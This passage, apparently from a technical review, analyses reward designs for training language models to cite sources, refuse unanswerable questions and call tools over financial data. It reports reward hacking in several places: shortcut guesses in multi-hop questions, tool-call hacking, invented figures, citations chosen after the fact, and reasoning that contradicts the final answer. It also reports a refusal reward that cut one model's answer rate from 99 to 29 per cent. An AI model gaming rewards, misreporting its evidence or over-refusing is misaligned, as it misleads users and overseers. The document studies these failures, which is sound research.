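The second stage uses 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable from the documents. A program compares the response with a standard refusal sentence and computes a similarity $s$ between 0 and 1. Anything above 0.85 counts as a refusal. The refusal reward is then:

| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Documents contain the answer | 0.5, plus any points for the answer and citation | 0 |
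| Documents do not contain it | 0 | $s$, which is close to 1 |

These numbers imply a point at which refusing becomes the better choice. Let $p$ be the probability that the documents contain the answer, and $v$ the average number of points that the model earns for its answer and citation when they do. Answering is worth $p(0.5+v)$ on average, and refusing is worth about $1-p$. Refusing is better when

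$$p < \frac{1}{1.5+v}$$

A model that always finds the answer and cites it correctly in one statement has $v = 1$, so it should refuse when $p$ is below 0.4. A model that never gets the answer right has $v = 0$ and should refuse below about 0.67. The threshold comes entirely from the points Sim and colleagues chose, so a developer would have to change them to make the model more cautious if a false answer would seriously harm a user.

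Sim and colleagues trained two versions of each of three small open models, one that reasons at length before answering and one that does not. They scored each model by averaging its results for correct answers, appropriate refusals and citations. Ground-GRPO raised this average by 11.5 points for the reasoning models and 7.0 for the others. For the reasoning models, using both stages beat using only the second in seven of nine comparisons, with the largest gain in refusals. Sim and colleagues argue that learning all three behaviours at once gives the model too noisy a signal.

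The refusal reward did not always work. The version of LLaMA-3.1-8B without reasoning at first answered between 1 and 4 per cent of questions. After training it answered all of them, including the 793 out of 1,000 ELI5 test questions that could not be answered from the documents. GRPO may have contributed, because once every sampled response to an unanswerable question is an answer, none earns the refusal reward and the model has no refusals to learn from.

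A few reasoning models concluded in their reasoning that the documents contained enough evidence, but then said in their final response that they had found no relevant information. A reward based on the final response penalizes this refusal in the same way as one where the model never found the evidence.

### Requiring a connected chain

When a question requires a model to find several facts in turn, rewarding only the answer encourages shortcuts. For example, a model might be asked, "Which firm audits the food company that bought the dairy founded by Marta Lind and has its head office in a port city?" It could notice that Halden Foods is in a port city, look up its auditor and never check whether Halden bought the dairy. If the guess is right, the model gets the full reward.

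Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, try to prevent this with *Citation-aware Rubric Rewards*. Before training, a language model splits the question into simple statements with gaps for the unknown names. The question about the auditor gives five:

1. Marta Lind founded dairy D.
2. Company C bought D.
3. C has its head office in city T.
4. T is a port.
5. Firm A audits C.

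The model's answer then goes through three checks. A judge model first looks for the name the answer gives each unknown and discards any statement with a name missing. The judge then reads the text the model obtained from its cited pages and decides which remaining statements that text fully supports. Finally, an ordinary program finds the statements that connect to the final answer through shared names. The rubric reward is the fraction of all statements that pass all three checks.

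Suppose the model names everything correctly, but no cited page shows that Halden bought the dairy, so statement 2 fails. Statement 1 has support, but only statement 2 linked the dairy to Halden. Without that link, statement 1 has no connection to the auditor and also fails. The reward is 3/5, or 0.6.

Only correct answers receive this reward. If $R_o$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the total is

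$$R = 0.7\,R_o + 0.3\,R_o\,\hat{R}_r$$

where $\hat{R}_r$ is the rubric reward divided by the highest one in the group. If the best answer in the group supports four of the five statements, the answer above gets $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.6/0.8 = 0.925$. A lucky guess with no evidence gets 0.7, and a wrong answer gets 0 no matter how well the model documents it. The evidence reward also gives GRPO something to learn from when every answer in a group is correct.

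Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 2,234 artificial questions of this type. They compared their method with GRPO using an answer-only reward, and tested both methods on four sets of difficult search questions. With the same text limit as in training, the new reward raised average accuracy by 5.1 percentage points for the small model and 2.6 for the large one. With twice that limit, the gains were 8.0 and 6.0 points.

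The answer-only reward made some results worse. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent searching, the large model with the extra room answered 20.5 per cent correctly before reinforcement learning. It scored 18.9 per cent after training on answers alone and 24.8 per cent after training with the evidence reward. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to shortcuts. During training, the model with the answer-only reward used its search tools less and less, while the model with the evidence reward began to use them more after an initial decline.

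The researchers also compared the large models on BrowseComp questions that all of them could answer within the usual limit. These questions had 10.1 statements on average. The model trained on answers alone supported and connected 4.0 of these statements, down from 4.5 before reinforcement learning. The model trained with the evidence reward supported and connected 5.2, so about half the statements still lacked a complete chain of evidence.

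Two design choices mattered in tests on the small model. Without the check for connections, average accuracy fell from 36.6 to 31.9 per cent, because the model learned to find names that fitted single statements but had nothing to do with the answer. When Zhang and colleagues extended the evidence reward to wrong answers, accuracy fell to 27.1 per cent, below the 28.7 per cent reached with the answer-only reward.

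GRPO reinforces answers that score above their group's mean, so rewarding wrong answers can do damage. For example, if one of eight answers is correct and earns 1, three are wrong but well documented and earn 0.3, and the other four are wrong and earn 0, the mean is about 0.24. Training then makes the three well-documented wrong answers more likely.

The method does not check for every kind of error. The judge receives all the cited pages together, so it can't check which page supports which statement, and useless citations aren't penalized. To limit this, the software uses at most 20 cited pages. The names in the middle of the chain also don't have to match the ones the question's creators had in mind, as long as the cited text supports them. Finally, the approach depends on questions that a model can split neatly into statements, unlike a request for a survey of a research field.

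### Building the question from the evidence

The rubrics for long reports can be faulty. A model that writes a rubric from only the question "How do heat pumps perform in cold climates?" has to guess what a good report should contain, so it may leave out something important or demand something that no source establishes. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this guesswork by collecting the evidence before writing the question.

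A language model divides a broad topic into a tree of narrower questions, up to three levels deep. It keeps a question only if it finds documents that help answer it. The narrowest questions become the rubric's criteria, and the model writes the main question by working back up the tree. Factual criteria come with supporting documents. Other criteria cover reasoning, such as whether the report compares two findings properly. A second model then checks the question and rubric, and corrects or discards them if necessary. This process produced 9,064 training examples from Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers.

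The reward for a report is

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

Here $R_{\text{cite}}$ grades the citations claim by claim, and $R_{\text{search}}$ encourages the model to search enough. A report that satisfies everything else can earn 0.8 with worthless citations, so the method relies mainly on the rubric to make the content match the evidence. In Ground-GRPO, by contrast, a bad citation cancels out a correct answer.

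Zhu and colleagues report that their model performs about as well as DR Tulu on three benchmarks after roughly one thirteenth of the computing time for reinforcement learning. Both models have 8 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues' run took about 750 GPU-hours. Shao and colleagues give 27,000 for DR Tulu's final run, 36 times as many, so Zhu and colleagues were presumably comparing against an earlier, shorter run. The two teams also used different chips. Zhu and colleagues' model probably did need less computing time, but the exact factor means little. Both systems reward citations, so the comparison can't show how much the citation reward contributes to either.

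### What the judge costs

The designs that need the least compute use no judge model. Ground-GRPO compares strings and runs an entailment model, which developers can host themselves. Huang and colleagues also use an entailment model to score citations, but they have to run it for every sentence and again for each citation.

Citation-aware Rubric Rewards need two judge calls per answer, one to find the names and one to check all the statements. A further call decides whether the final answer is correct. Although the number of calls is small, the judge has to read the text of every cited page. Zhang and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with human ones on ten of their model's attempts and found that they agreed on 97.7 per cent of the names and 95.1 per cent of the statements. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small and comes from one model.

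Grading every claim in a long report takes more compute. At each training step, DR Tulu writes eight answers to each of 32 questions, 256 in total. On a benchmark of scientific questions, the finished model averaged about 36 citations per answer. If each citation belonged to a different claim, and the judge graded support and relevance separately, one step would require about 18,000 judgments at that rate. Developers can combine several judgments in one call, but the total number of judgments remains large.

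Shao and colleagues switched the citation reward off after 650 of their 4,000 steps because it had stopped improving and its many calls slowed training dramatically. Citation quality later dropped under the rubric reward alone, so they switched the citation reward back on for steps 3,350 to 4,000. Using the citation reward only some of the time may still be a sensible way to save money.

A weaker judge could also save money. Shao and colleagues replaced the commercial models they used as judge and rubric writer with Qwen3-8B, the small open model from which they had started DR Tulu's training. After 1,000 steps, the average score on four benchmarks had risen from 53.9 to 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the commercial models.

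### Do the answers improve as well?

Rewarding citations could improve answers by forcing the model to look at the evidence, or worsen them by distracting it from the question. There is experimental evidence both that it helps and that it hurts.

Huang and colleagues trained separate versions of their model with some of the rewards removed. On ASQA, the version rewarded only for facts found 41.3 per cent of the expected ones, the version rewarded only for citations found 39.8 per cent, and the version with both rewards found 40.2 per cent. The differences were larger on QAMPARI, where the three versions found 23.1, 12.6 and 17.5 per cent. Adding the citation reward to the fact reward therefore reduced the number of correct facts, though on QAMPARI it also made the answers shorter and a larger share of the listed items correct. On ASQA, it raised citation recall from 49.5 to 77.7 per cent.

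Some loss of facts is hard to avoid when a model may say only what its sources support. For ELI5, the retrieved passages contained 9 per cent of the expected facts, while ChatGPT's answers contained 13 per cent, partly because it used what it had learned in training. A citation reward discourages claims that the sources don't support, even when they are correct.

On ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions that Huang and colleagues had not used for training, their model became much better at showing where its claims came from but not noticeably more accurate. The share of supported sentences rose from 51.3 to 66.1 per cent, while the share of factual claims rose only from 83.5 to 83.8 per cent.

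Sim and colleagues found a similar trade-off in models already trained on good examples from GPT-4. Ground-GRPO raised these models' citation scores by 2.4 points on average but lowered their answer correctness scores by 6.2. Some of this loss may come from the scoring, because a correct answer with slightly different wording can fail an exact match. The models also became more cautious, often giving only one or two items when the documents contained more. On ELI5, which has longer answers, the combined score still rose by about 4 points.

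Refusals make these results even harder to interpret. On ExpertQA, Ground-GRPO raised the combined score of one Qwen3-8B model from 39.1 to 60.9, but the share of questions it answered fell from 99 to 29 per cent, and its score for correct answers fell from 37.0 to 29.6. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a user minds getting no answer.

DR Tulu provides the most direct test of a citation reward in long reports. Shao and colleagues trained a model with the reward for 650 steps, then continued training two copies to step 1,300, one with the reward and one without. The average scores were 60.6 with it and 61.2 without it. With only one run of each kind, such a small difference is not evidence of harm, but it suggests that the reward was not improving the reports at that stage. The experiment cannot show what would have happened without the reward from the start.

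Over the full course of reinforcement learning, DR Tulu's citation precision rose from 65.3 to 90.5 per cent and its citation recall from 51.6 to 71.6 per cent. Training combined the rubrics, the citation reward and the search reward, and Shao and colleagues attribute most of the overall gain in quality to the rubrics.

Only Zhang and colleagues found a clear gain in correct answers from rewarding evidence. Their questions are unusual in that any unchecked step can introduce an error, so a model that has to document every step will also catch more of its own mistakes. In a long report, however, the model can add a citation to a finished sentence without otherwise changing it. The gain partly carried over to a benchmark of long research reports that was not used in training, where the large model scored 42.0 with the evidence reward and 39.3 with the answer-only reward.

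It is less clear that the citations themselves caused the gain. Zhang and colleagues' reward also requires the model to name every intermediate person, company or place and to connect them all to the answer. They tested the reward without the check for names and without the check for connections, but not with both checks and no citation requirement. Making the model work through the whole question might produce much of the same gain.

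## How are calculations and tool calls over trusted data rewarded?

Company accounts don't contain every figure people want. If Halden's annual report gives revenue for 2024 and 2025 but no growth rate, the model has nothing to quote and must calculate the rate. It can then offer the calculation as evidence, written as a short program.

Besides being rerunnable, the code names the rows and columns it reads, so a checker can trace each input to a cell in the table. An interpreter, the software that runs the code, also does the arithmetic instead of the language model, which produces digits the same way it produces words. *Fin-R1* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an error that can occur without an interpreter. A model had to work out a company's price-earnings ratio, the share price divided by the earnings per share. It correctly divided 40 yuan by 4 yuan and got 10, but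 ended its answer with "100 times".

Rerunning a program can't show that it uses the right inputs and formula. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Arithmetic Gap*, measured how much programs help models that have had no special training. They asked four models for 14 financial indicators from 95 annual reports of Chinese liquor companies. The models either answered directly, reasoned in text first, or listed the figures and formulas they needed and then wrote a program, which they could correct if it failed. The table gives some of the results.

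| Model and task | Direct answer | Reasoning in text | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, indicators that combine two financial statements | 6.9% | 29.3% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, revenue growth | 88.4% | 89.5% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, operating cash flow (a plain lookup) | 92.6% | 92.6% | 68.4% |
| GPT-oss-120B, inventory turnover days | 2.1% | 4.2% | 25.3% |

Programs helped most with complicated calculations. They didn't improve answers about revenue growth in three of the four models, and they made the smaller models worse at copying a figure straight from the report. An interpreter divides correctly, so the many remaining errors must have come from the choice of figures or formulas, faulty code, or the scanning of the reports. The input also contained separate statements for the whole group and for the parent company alone, which makes it easy to take a figure from the wrong one.

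### Scoring four programs

Suppose a table in Halden's report gives revenue in millions of dollars. Revenue rises from 480 to 540 in the row for the whole group and from 96 to 108 in the row for the frozen-food segment. The question asks by what percentage the group's revenue grew in 2025.

A model writes four programs. The first is correct. The second reads the segment row by mistake but still gets the right answer, because 12 divided by 96 is also 12.5 per cent. The third reads the correct row but divides by 540. The fourth reads the correct row but treats the figures as thousands of dollars. The table shows each program's score under an answer-only reward, a reward for code that runs, and a reward for reading the right cells.

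| Program | Result | Answer matches | Code runs | Right cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group row, divided by 480 | 12.5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Segment row, divided by 96 | 12.5% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Group row, divided by 540 | 11.1% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Group row, taken as thousands | 12.5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If these four programs form a GRPO group, the reward for code that runs provides no training signal, because all four earn it. The answer-only reward gives the segment program the same advantage as the correct one, about +0.58, so training makes both more likely. The cell reward rejects the segment program but accepts the one with the wrong formula. Requiring both the right answer and the right cells rejects both faulty programs.

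None of these rewards detects the mistake about thousands, because the unit cancels out in a percentage. The mistake would change the answer if the question asked for the increase in dollars, which is $60 million.

| Program | Result | Number matches | Number and unit match | Right cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group row, taken as millions | $60 million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Segment row, taken as millions | $12 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
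| Group row, taken as thousands | $60 thousand | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Here, only checking the answer reveals the error in the segment program. An answer stated in thousands instead of millions passes a check that compares only the number. It also passes the cell check, because the program read the right cells. To catch this error, a reward has to check the unit explicitly.

A calculation that uses the wrong rows rarely gives exactly the right percentage. It is more likely to be marked correct if the reward allows rounding, and much more likely if the question is yes-or-no, such as whether revenue grew by more than 10 per cent.

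### Deciding when two numbers match

Much of the training on tables still rewards only the answer. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) takes about 15,000 questions from two datasets of complex tables and rewards answers with the same matching program it uses for mathematics.

Financial answers are harder to match than most mathematical ones. If the reference answer is 46184055450.1, a strict comparison rejects "$46.18 billion". Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by using a judge model, Qwen2.5-Max, instead of a fixed numerical tolerance. They instruct the judge to accept a different format, such as 98% for 0.98, and an answer that agrees with the reference after rounding, such as 1.98 for 2. An answer earns 1 point if the judge accepts it and another point if it follows the required format.

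The rounding rule makes the tolerance depend on how the reference is written. Read literally, it accepts anything from 1.5 to 2.5 when the reference is 2, but only 12.45 to 12.55 when the reference is 12.5. The judge also doesn't see the question. Liu and colleagues tested a related Qwen model on 100 questions, five times each. It disagreed with human graders 0.4 per cent of the time, rising to 8.0 per cent when they added the question to its instructions. However, without the question, a judge can't determine whether a reference of "60" means 60 million or 60 thousand.

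Liu and colleagues trained Fin-R1, a model with 7 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, on 60,091 examples in English and Chinese. They then trained it with GRPO, using only questions with a definite answer. The table shows the scores on FinQA, whose questions require calculations from company reports, and on ConvFinQA, which puts such questions into a conversation.

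| Training | FinQA | ConvFinQA | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 66.0 | 65.6 |
| GRPO only | 62.1 | 76.3 | 67.8 |
| Imitation only | 73.0 | 81.0 | 71.9 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 76.0 | 85.0 | 75.2 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. The training collection also included questions from both datasets, so the model had trained on this kind of question. GRPO on its own often produced incoherent text, including an answer about a price-earnings ratio that contained the words "apple banana". The reward depends on the final answer and the format, so it doesn't encourage readable reasoning.

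The matching rule may affect scores more than the training does. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.0 on FinQA with Liu and colleagues' judge, but 37.4 in *TableMind* (Jiang, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which required an exact match. The two teams also used different prompts and samples of questions, so the matching rule may not explain the whole gap. Still, comparing FinQA scores from different papers without checking how each team matched the answers would be a mistake.

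### Choosing questions that a program can check

A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by leaving out questions whose answers are hard to check. Hayrapetyan, Kalmykov and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning*, trained a small classifier to find checkable questions. It accepts numerical calculations, multiple-choice questions and others whose answers a short parser can extract and compare. It would accept a question about Halden's revenue growth and reject one about whether Halden is a good investment. In a test, 98 per cent of the questions it accepted were checkable, and it accepted 92 per cent of all the checkable questions.

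A second classifier identifies questions that lack the information needed to answer them, such as those that refer to a missing table. Synthetic questions often have this fault, and Hayrapetyan and colleagues warn that training on them can teach a model to invent what is missing. For reinforcement learning, they prefer a precise reward on fewer questions to a noisy reward on many.

Two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, were trained using GRPO with rule-based rewards. On a test of 778 financial questions, accuracy rose from 56.0 to 59.0 per cent for the smaller model and from 61.0 to 64.0 per cent for the larger, a gain of about 23 questions each. A judge model scored the answers. Most of the questions are about professional exams and trading, and only 114 are from FinQA.

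These gains are modest but consistent across both models. We can't tell whether selecting the questions caused them, because there was no comparison with GRPO on unselected questions. The team also used a judge model's rewards to train a larger model on questions the larger model usually got wrong, which raised its score by only 0.4 points. That model had started at 79.2 per cent and had already received other financial training, so the two results are weak evidence about which kind of reward is better.

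All of these rewards still depend only on the answer. A checkable question makes it easier to tell whether 12.5 per cent is right, but the segment program receives the full reward anyway.

### Learning from programs that give the right answer

Programs can also serve as training examples. Dong, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Gold-Guided Programmatic Distillation for Financial Reasoning over Hybrid Tables and Text*, used a large model as a teacher and a small one as a student. They took 6,603 training questions from TAT-QA, a dataset of questions about financial tables and the text around them. Training had two rounds:

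1. The teacher, Qwen2.5-72B, received each question with its table, its text and the correct derivation, which for Halden would be $(540-480)/480$. It wrote a Python program that had to output both a number and a scale, such as thousand, million or per cent. The researchers ran the programs and kept the 5,190 that gave the correct number and scale. The student, Qwen2.5-7B, then learned to write these programs without seeing the derivations.
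2. The student tried the remaining 1,413 questions five times each. In the best version, at least one program gave the correct answer for 979 of them. The researchers added these programs to the training examples and trained the student again.

Although this is imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning, the filter works like a reward of 1 for a program that runs and reproduces the reference answer, and 0 for any other program.

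The untrained student answered 46.3 per cent of the 831 test questions correctly. It reached 84.7 per cent after the first round and 87.0 per cent after the second. The teacher scored 69.6 per cent, and 78.5 per cent when given the derivation as a hint. The number of answers wrong only in scale fell from 122 to 22, which suggests that checking the scale during training helps with errors such as writing "thousand" for "million".

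Programs don't account for the whole gain, since the student also learned the required format and trained on thousands of questions from the same dataset. TAT-LLM, an earlier model fine-tuned to reason through such questions in stages, scored 82.7 per cent. The student answered about 36 more questions correctly, but the two models differ in more than their use of programs.

The filter doesn't check which cells a program used, so it would keep the Halden segment program. Such a program is less likely in the first round, when the derivation shows the teacher which numbers to use. In the second round the student has no such hint and gets five attempts at each question the teacher failed, so a wrong program is more likely to reach the right answer by accident. Someone would have to inspect a sample of the 979 programs to find out how often this happened.

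### Rewarding the right cells

Other designs check the inputs directly. *MERIT* (2026), which deals with images of tables, requires the model to list the cells it relied on, the calculation and the answer. It rewards each of these separately, along with the format. The reward for cells is

$$r_{\text{cells}} = \frac{2N_{\text{match}}}{N_{\text{listed}}+N_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $N_{\text{listed}}$ is the number of cells the model lists, $N_{\text{ref}}$ the number in the reference, and $N_{\text{match}}$ the number that agree. A cell counts as a match only if its row, column and value all agree with the same reference cell. The two segment cells would therefore earn 0. Listing all four cells in the Halden table would earn $2 \times 2/(4+2) = 0.67$, so a model can't get full marks by listing everything.

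*Reasoning-Table* (2025) also has the model mark cells as it reasons. It scores them by dividing the number of correct cells by the number that appear in either the model's list or the reference. It doesn't simply add this score to the reward for the answer, because a model could then earn a high reward by marking the right cells even if its answer was wrong. Zhang and colleagues found this problem with citations, when rewarding evidence for wrong answers reduced accuracy.

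*EviDARL* (2026) deals with questions that require several tables, and divides the work between two models. One writes code that assembles the relevant data, and the other uses that data to answer the question. The reward for the model that assembles the data is

$$R = I_{\text{exec}}\,(0.20\,r_{\text{col}} + 0.70\,r_{\text{util}} + 0.10\,r_{\text{fmt}} - \text{penalties})$$

Here $I_{\text{exec}}$ is 1 if the code runs and 0 if it doesn't, so code that fails gets no reward. The column score $r_{\text{col}}$ measures whether the data includes the columns that GPT-5.5 labels as necessary, $r_{\text{util}}$ is 1 if the second model gives the right answer, and $r_{\text{fmt}}$ scores the format.

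Checking only the columns isn't enough for the Halden question, because the years are columns but the group and the segment are rows. Data containing only the segment row would still have every necessary column, and if the second model used it to calculate 12.5 per cent, the code would earn full marks.

Checking individual cells is stricter, but someone has to identify the correct cells for every training question. Annual reports also repeat figures. If the reference cells are in the income statement and the model takes the same 480 and 540 from a five-year summary, the cell reward is 0 even though the calculation is correct. A fair reward would need to accept every equivalent location.

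A model can work out an answer one way and then list the cells that earn a higher reward, so its list may not match the cells it used. If a program does the calculation, the software can log every cell the program reads, just as it logs a database query.

### Rewarding the right tool and parameters

In a live financial service, a model usually gets data through tools that each return one kind of information. The model has to choose a tool and fill in its parameters, such as the company and the year. In *Data-Driven Function Calling Improvements in Large Language Model for Online Financial QA*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this for Yuanbao, a Tencent chat service.

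Their reward compares the model's tool calls with a reference list:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = F1_{\text{tools}} + F1_{\text{names}} + EM_{\text{values}}$$

$F1_{\text{tools}}$ measures how well the chosen tools match the reference, and $F1_{\text{names}}$ does the same for the parameter names. $EM_{\text{values}}$ is the share of parameter values that match exactly. Each term is at most 1, so their sum is at most 3. The model can also earn a point for the correct format.

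Suppose the correct call for Halden's 2025 revenue uses one tool with four parameters: company, item, year and level (group or segment).

| Model's call | $F1_{\text{tools}}$ | $F1_{\text{names}}$ | $EM_{\text{values}}$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Segment instead of group | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Level left out | 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 2.61 |
| Only the item correct | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

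The call for the wrong segment returns $108 million instead of $540 million, yet it keeps 92 per cent of the points. A call for the wrong company, year and level keeps 75 per cent. Partial marks are useful early in training, when few calls are fully correct, because they distinguish better attempts from worse ones. Later they can be too generous, because if a GRPO group contains no correct call, training reinforces the highest-scoring wrong one. A developer who most wants to avoid wrong figures could give a call no points when its company, period or level is wrong.

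Requiring an exact match for values also makes the reference list very important. Tang and colleagues note that users may call Tencent "700", its stock code, or "Goose Factory", a nickname. The model has to convert both into the value the tool expects.

To build the reference lists, financial experts first labelled a small set of questions. For new questions from users, a more powerful model produced a second list of calls to compare with the list from the model already in service. The researchers accepted the list if the two agreed, and experts decided if they didn't. This saves a lot of expert time, but an error that both models make goes into the training data unnoticed. The researchers also generated new questions wherever a parameter's values varied too little. Two experts reviewed 500 of the generated examples and found 90 per cent usable as they were, 6 per cent needing small corrections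 and 4 per cent too faulty to keep.

Tang and colleagues tested the finished system on 350 questions, which involved nearly 2,000 sets of tool calls. They report that the F1 score for tool calls improved by 39.1 per cent, the rate at which calls ran successfully by 40.7 per cent, and the accuracy of final answers by 20.3 per cent. Reviewers preferred the finished system's result in 72 per cent of cases and the old system's in 16 per cent.

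These are large gains in a working product, but they can't all be credited to the reward. The earlier model was trained only by imitation on the original expert-labelled data, while the new one had both more data and reinforcement learning. On six public tests of tool use outside finance, the same approach raised the average F1 of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.67 to 0.79. That training also combined imitation with reinforcement learning, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the reward either.

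### Paying for the call or only for the answer

Reference lists of tool calls take work to make, and scoring a model against them can penalize it for finding another good route to the answer. *Search-R1* (2025) uses no such lists. It trains a model to alternate between reasoning and searching, and rewards only the final answer. This training improved two models' results by an average of 41 and 20 per cent, in relative terms, over systems that add retrieved documents to the input. *ReSearch* (2025) rewards only the answer and the format.

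So a model can learn to use a tool without being rewarded for it, provided that using the tool leads to more correct answers. This condition often holds in finance, because a model can't have learned last week's share price in training. It holds less often for famous companies and older figures, where the model may already know the answer without looking it up. An answer-only reward also can't teach tool use to a model that never tries the tool. *R1-Searcher* (2025) therefore trains the model first to use the search system and then to answer questions with it.

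Jiang and colleagues pay for tool calls mainly at the start. Their model, TableMind, answers questions about tables by writing and running Python code. It earns 1 point for a correct answer, 1 for the format, and a tool reward of

$$R_{\text{tool}} = e^{-0.05s}\,(0.5\,I_{\text{success}} - 0.01\,N^2)$$

where $s$ is the number of training steps so far, $I_{\text{success}}$ is 1 if at least one call succeeded, and $N$ is the number of rounds of tool use. At the start, one successful call is worth 0.49, a success that takes three rounds is worth 0.41, and three failed rounds cost 0.09. By step 50, the 0.49 has shrunk to 0.04, and by step 100 to 0.003.

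The model's use of tools rose sharply between steps 41 and 70 and then settled near 100 per cent. The share of its code that ran and gave the expected result rose from about 60 to nearly 90 per cent during training. When Jiang and colleagues removed the tool reward, accuracy fell and the model made longer, more repetitive series of calls. The full model scored 42.0 on FinQA, which it hadn't seen in training, against 41.3 for the next best model in the comparison.

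A tool reward can keep encouraging tool use after it has become small, because the formula for the advantage divides by the spread of rewards within the group. If eight answers are all correct and only one used a tool, that one gets an advantage of about +2.65 whether its bonus is 0.49 or 0.003. A shrinking bonus therefore keeps its full effect whenever the answers' other rewards are tied, and a developer would have to set it to zero to remove that effect. So although the tool reward was already small when tool use rose, this doesn't show that correct answers drove the rise.

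A model can earn high rewards both for well-formed calls and for correct answers even when its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return, which *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls *tool-call hacking*. For example, a model could query Halden's revenue, ignore the result and give a memorized growth rate.

### When there is no reference answer

An analyst may want a long report on Halden's prospects instead of a single figure, with no correct answer to compare it against. AgentScope is a software project for building AI agents, and its *How to Train a Finance Deep Research Agent* describes how the developers trained a model for this kind of work on about 1,000 research questions without reference answers.

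The main reward was for analysis, meaning how well the report organizes evidence and reasons from it. According to AgentScope, rewarding only analysis encouraged the model to skip its tools and invent data. This makes sense because a well-argued report can look as good with made-up figures, and inventing them takes less effort than finding them. The developers therefore added rewards for factual accuracy, traceable citations and presentation, and a penalty for making almost no tool calls.

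A judge model extracts the relevant information from each report, and fixed rules turn that information into a score. The developers found this more stable and easier to debug than letting the judge choose the score.

Models also avoided the tools and made up data when the tools were unreliable during training. Financial data services limit the number of requests and sometimes fail to respond in time, so the developers retried failed calls and stored the results. The same request then always returned the same data. Storing results also reduces the number of requests GRPO has to make, because several attempts at one question often repeat the same requests. It makes GRPO's comparisons fairer too, since one attempt can't score lower than another just because a data service was down.

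During training, the total reward rose from about 0.54 to 0.75, and the analysis score rose from about 0.30 to more than 0.60. The score for grounding in evidence stayed between about 0.90 and 0.95. In one example, citations rose from about 10 to 21. On DeepResearch Bench, a public test of research reports, the model scored 0.476, compared with 0.422 for Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025.

All of this comes from the developers' own report. They don't state how often the model invented data, and they don't compare training runs that differ only in the added rewards. A model can also easily avoid the penalty for making almost no tool calls by making a few and ignoring the results. Preventing invented figures therefore depends on the rewards for accuracy and citations, and on the judge extracting each figure correctly before the rules score it.

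## Do models use the sources they cite?

A model can ignore a page that it cites, just as it can ignore the result of a database query. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a page that supports this. The citation is correct whether or not the model used the page, but it is faithful only if the page influenced the answer.

A model can earn a reward for citing a supporting source whether it used that source to write the answer (a faithful citation) or chose it to fit an answer it already had (a post-rationalization). Some systems can't produce faithful citations because they write the answer first and search for sources afterwards. Wallat and colleagues argue that a faithful model answering from memory would cite itself or cite nothing.

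An experimenter has to change what the model reads to find out whether a citation depends on its source. Wallat and colleagues derive two testable consequences of faithfulness. If the experimenter alters the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its answer or rely on other evidence or its memory. If the experimenter adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should too.

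### Planting the model's words in another document

Wallat and colleagues built an experiment on irrelevant material:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved documents and cites them.
2. The experimenters take a short phrase that the model has cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a different document.
3. The model answers the question again, with the altered document among its sources.
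4. The experimenters check whether the model now cites the altered document.

The experiment tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to cite retrieved documents. Among the answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12 per cent of the time when that document came from a random page, 57 per cent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 per cent when the model had already cited it for something else.

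These figures don't show how often the model would have cited the same document with nothing planted in it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that control and repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They planted whichever four consecutive words of a claim had the most letters in total.

In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

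The control matters less when the planted words go into a passage that the model ignored. Deleting those words restores the original input exactly, and because the model always picked its most likely next token, it repeats its original answer. The control rate is therefore zero.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested passages that the model had already cited for another sentence, planting words from a claim in them. Counting any citation of the passage, the rate was 100 per cent in the control and fell to between 79 and 90 per cent when the words were planted. When they counted only citations attached to the claim that the words came from, the model cited the altered passage for between 11 and 20 per cent of claims. Wallat and colleagues' 55 per cent comes from this kind of document without a control, so it may include citations that the model would have made anyway.

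### Does training for correct answers help?

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, that other researchers had trained from the same base model. The training rewarded all three for correct final answers and also rewarded R-Search for steps in its search. It did not reward any of them for citing the passage they used.

The table shows how often each model's citation moved to a passage it had not cited before. The control rate is zero throughout, so the planted words account for all these moves.

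| Model | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 2.9% (25 of 864) |
| Search-R1 | 12.8% | 13.4% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| ReSearch | 14.1% | 7.5% | 13.6% | 3.6% |
| R-Search | 14.7% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 5.9% |
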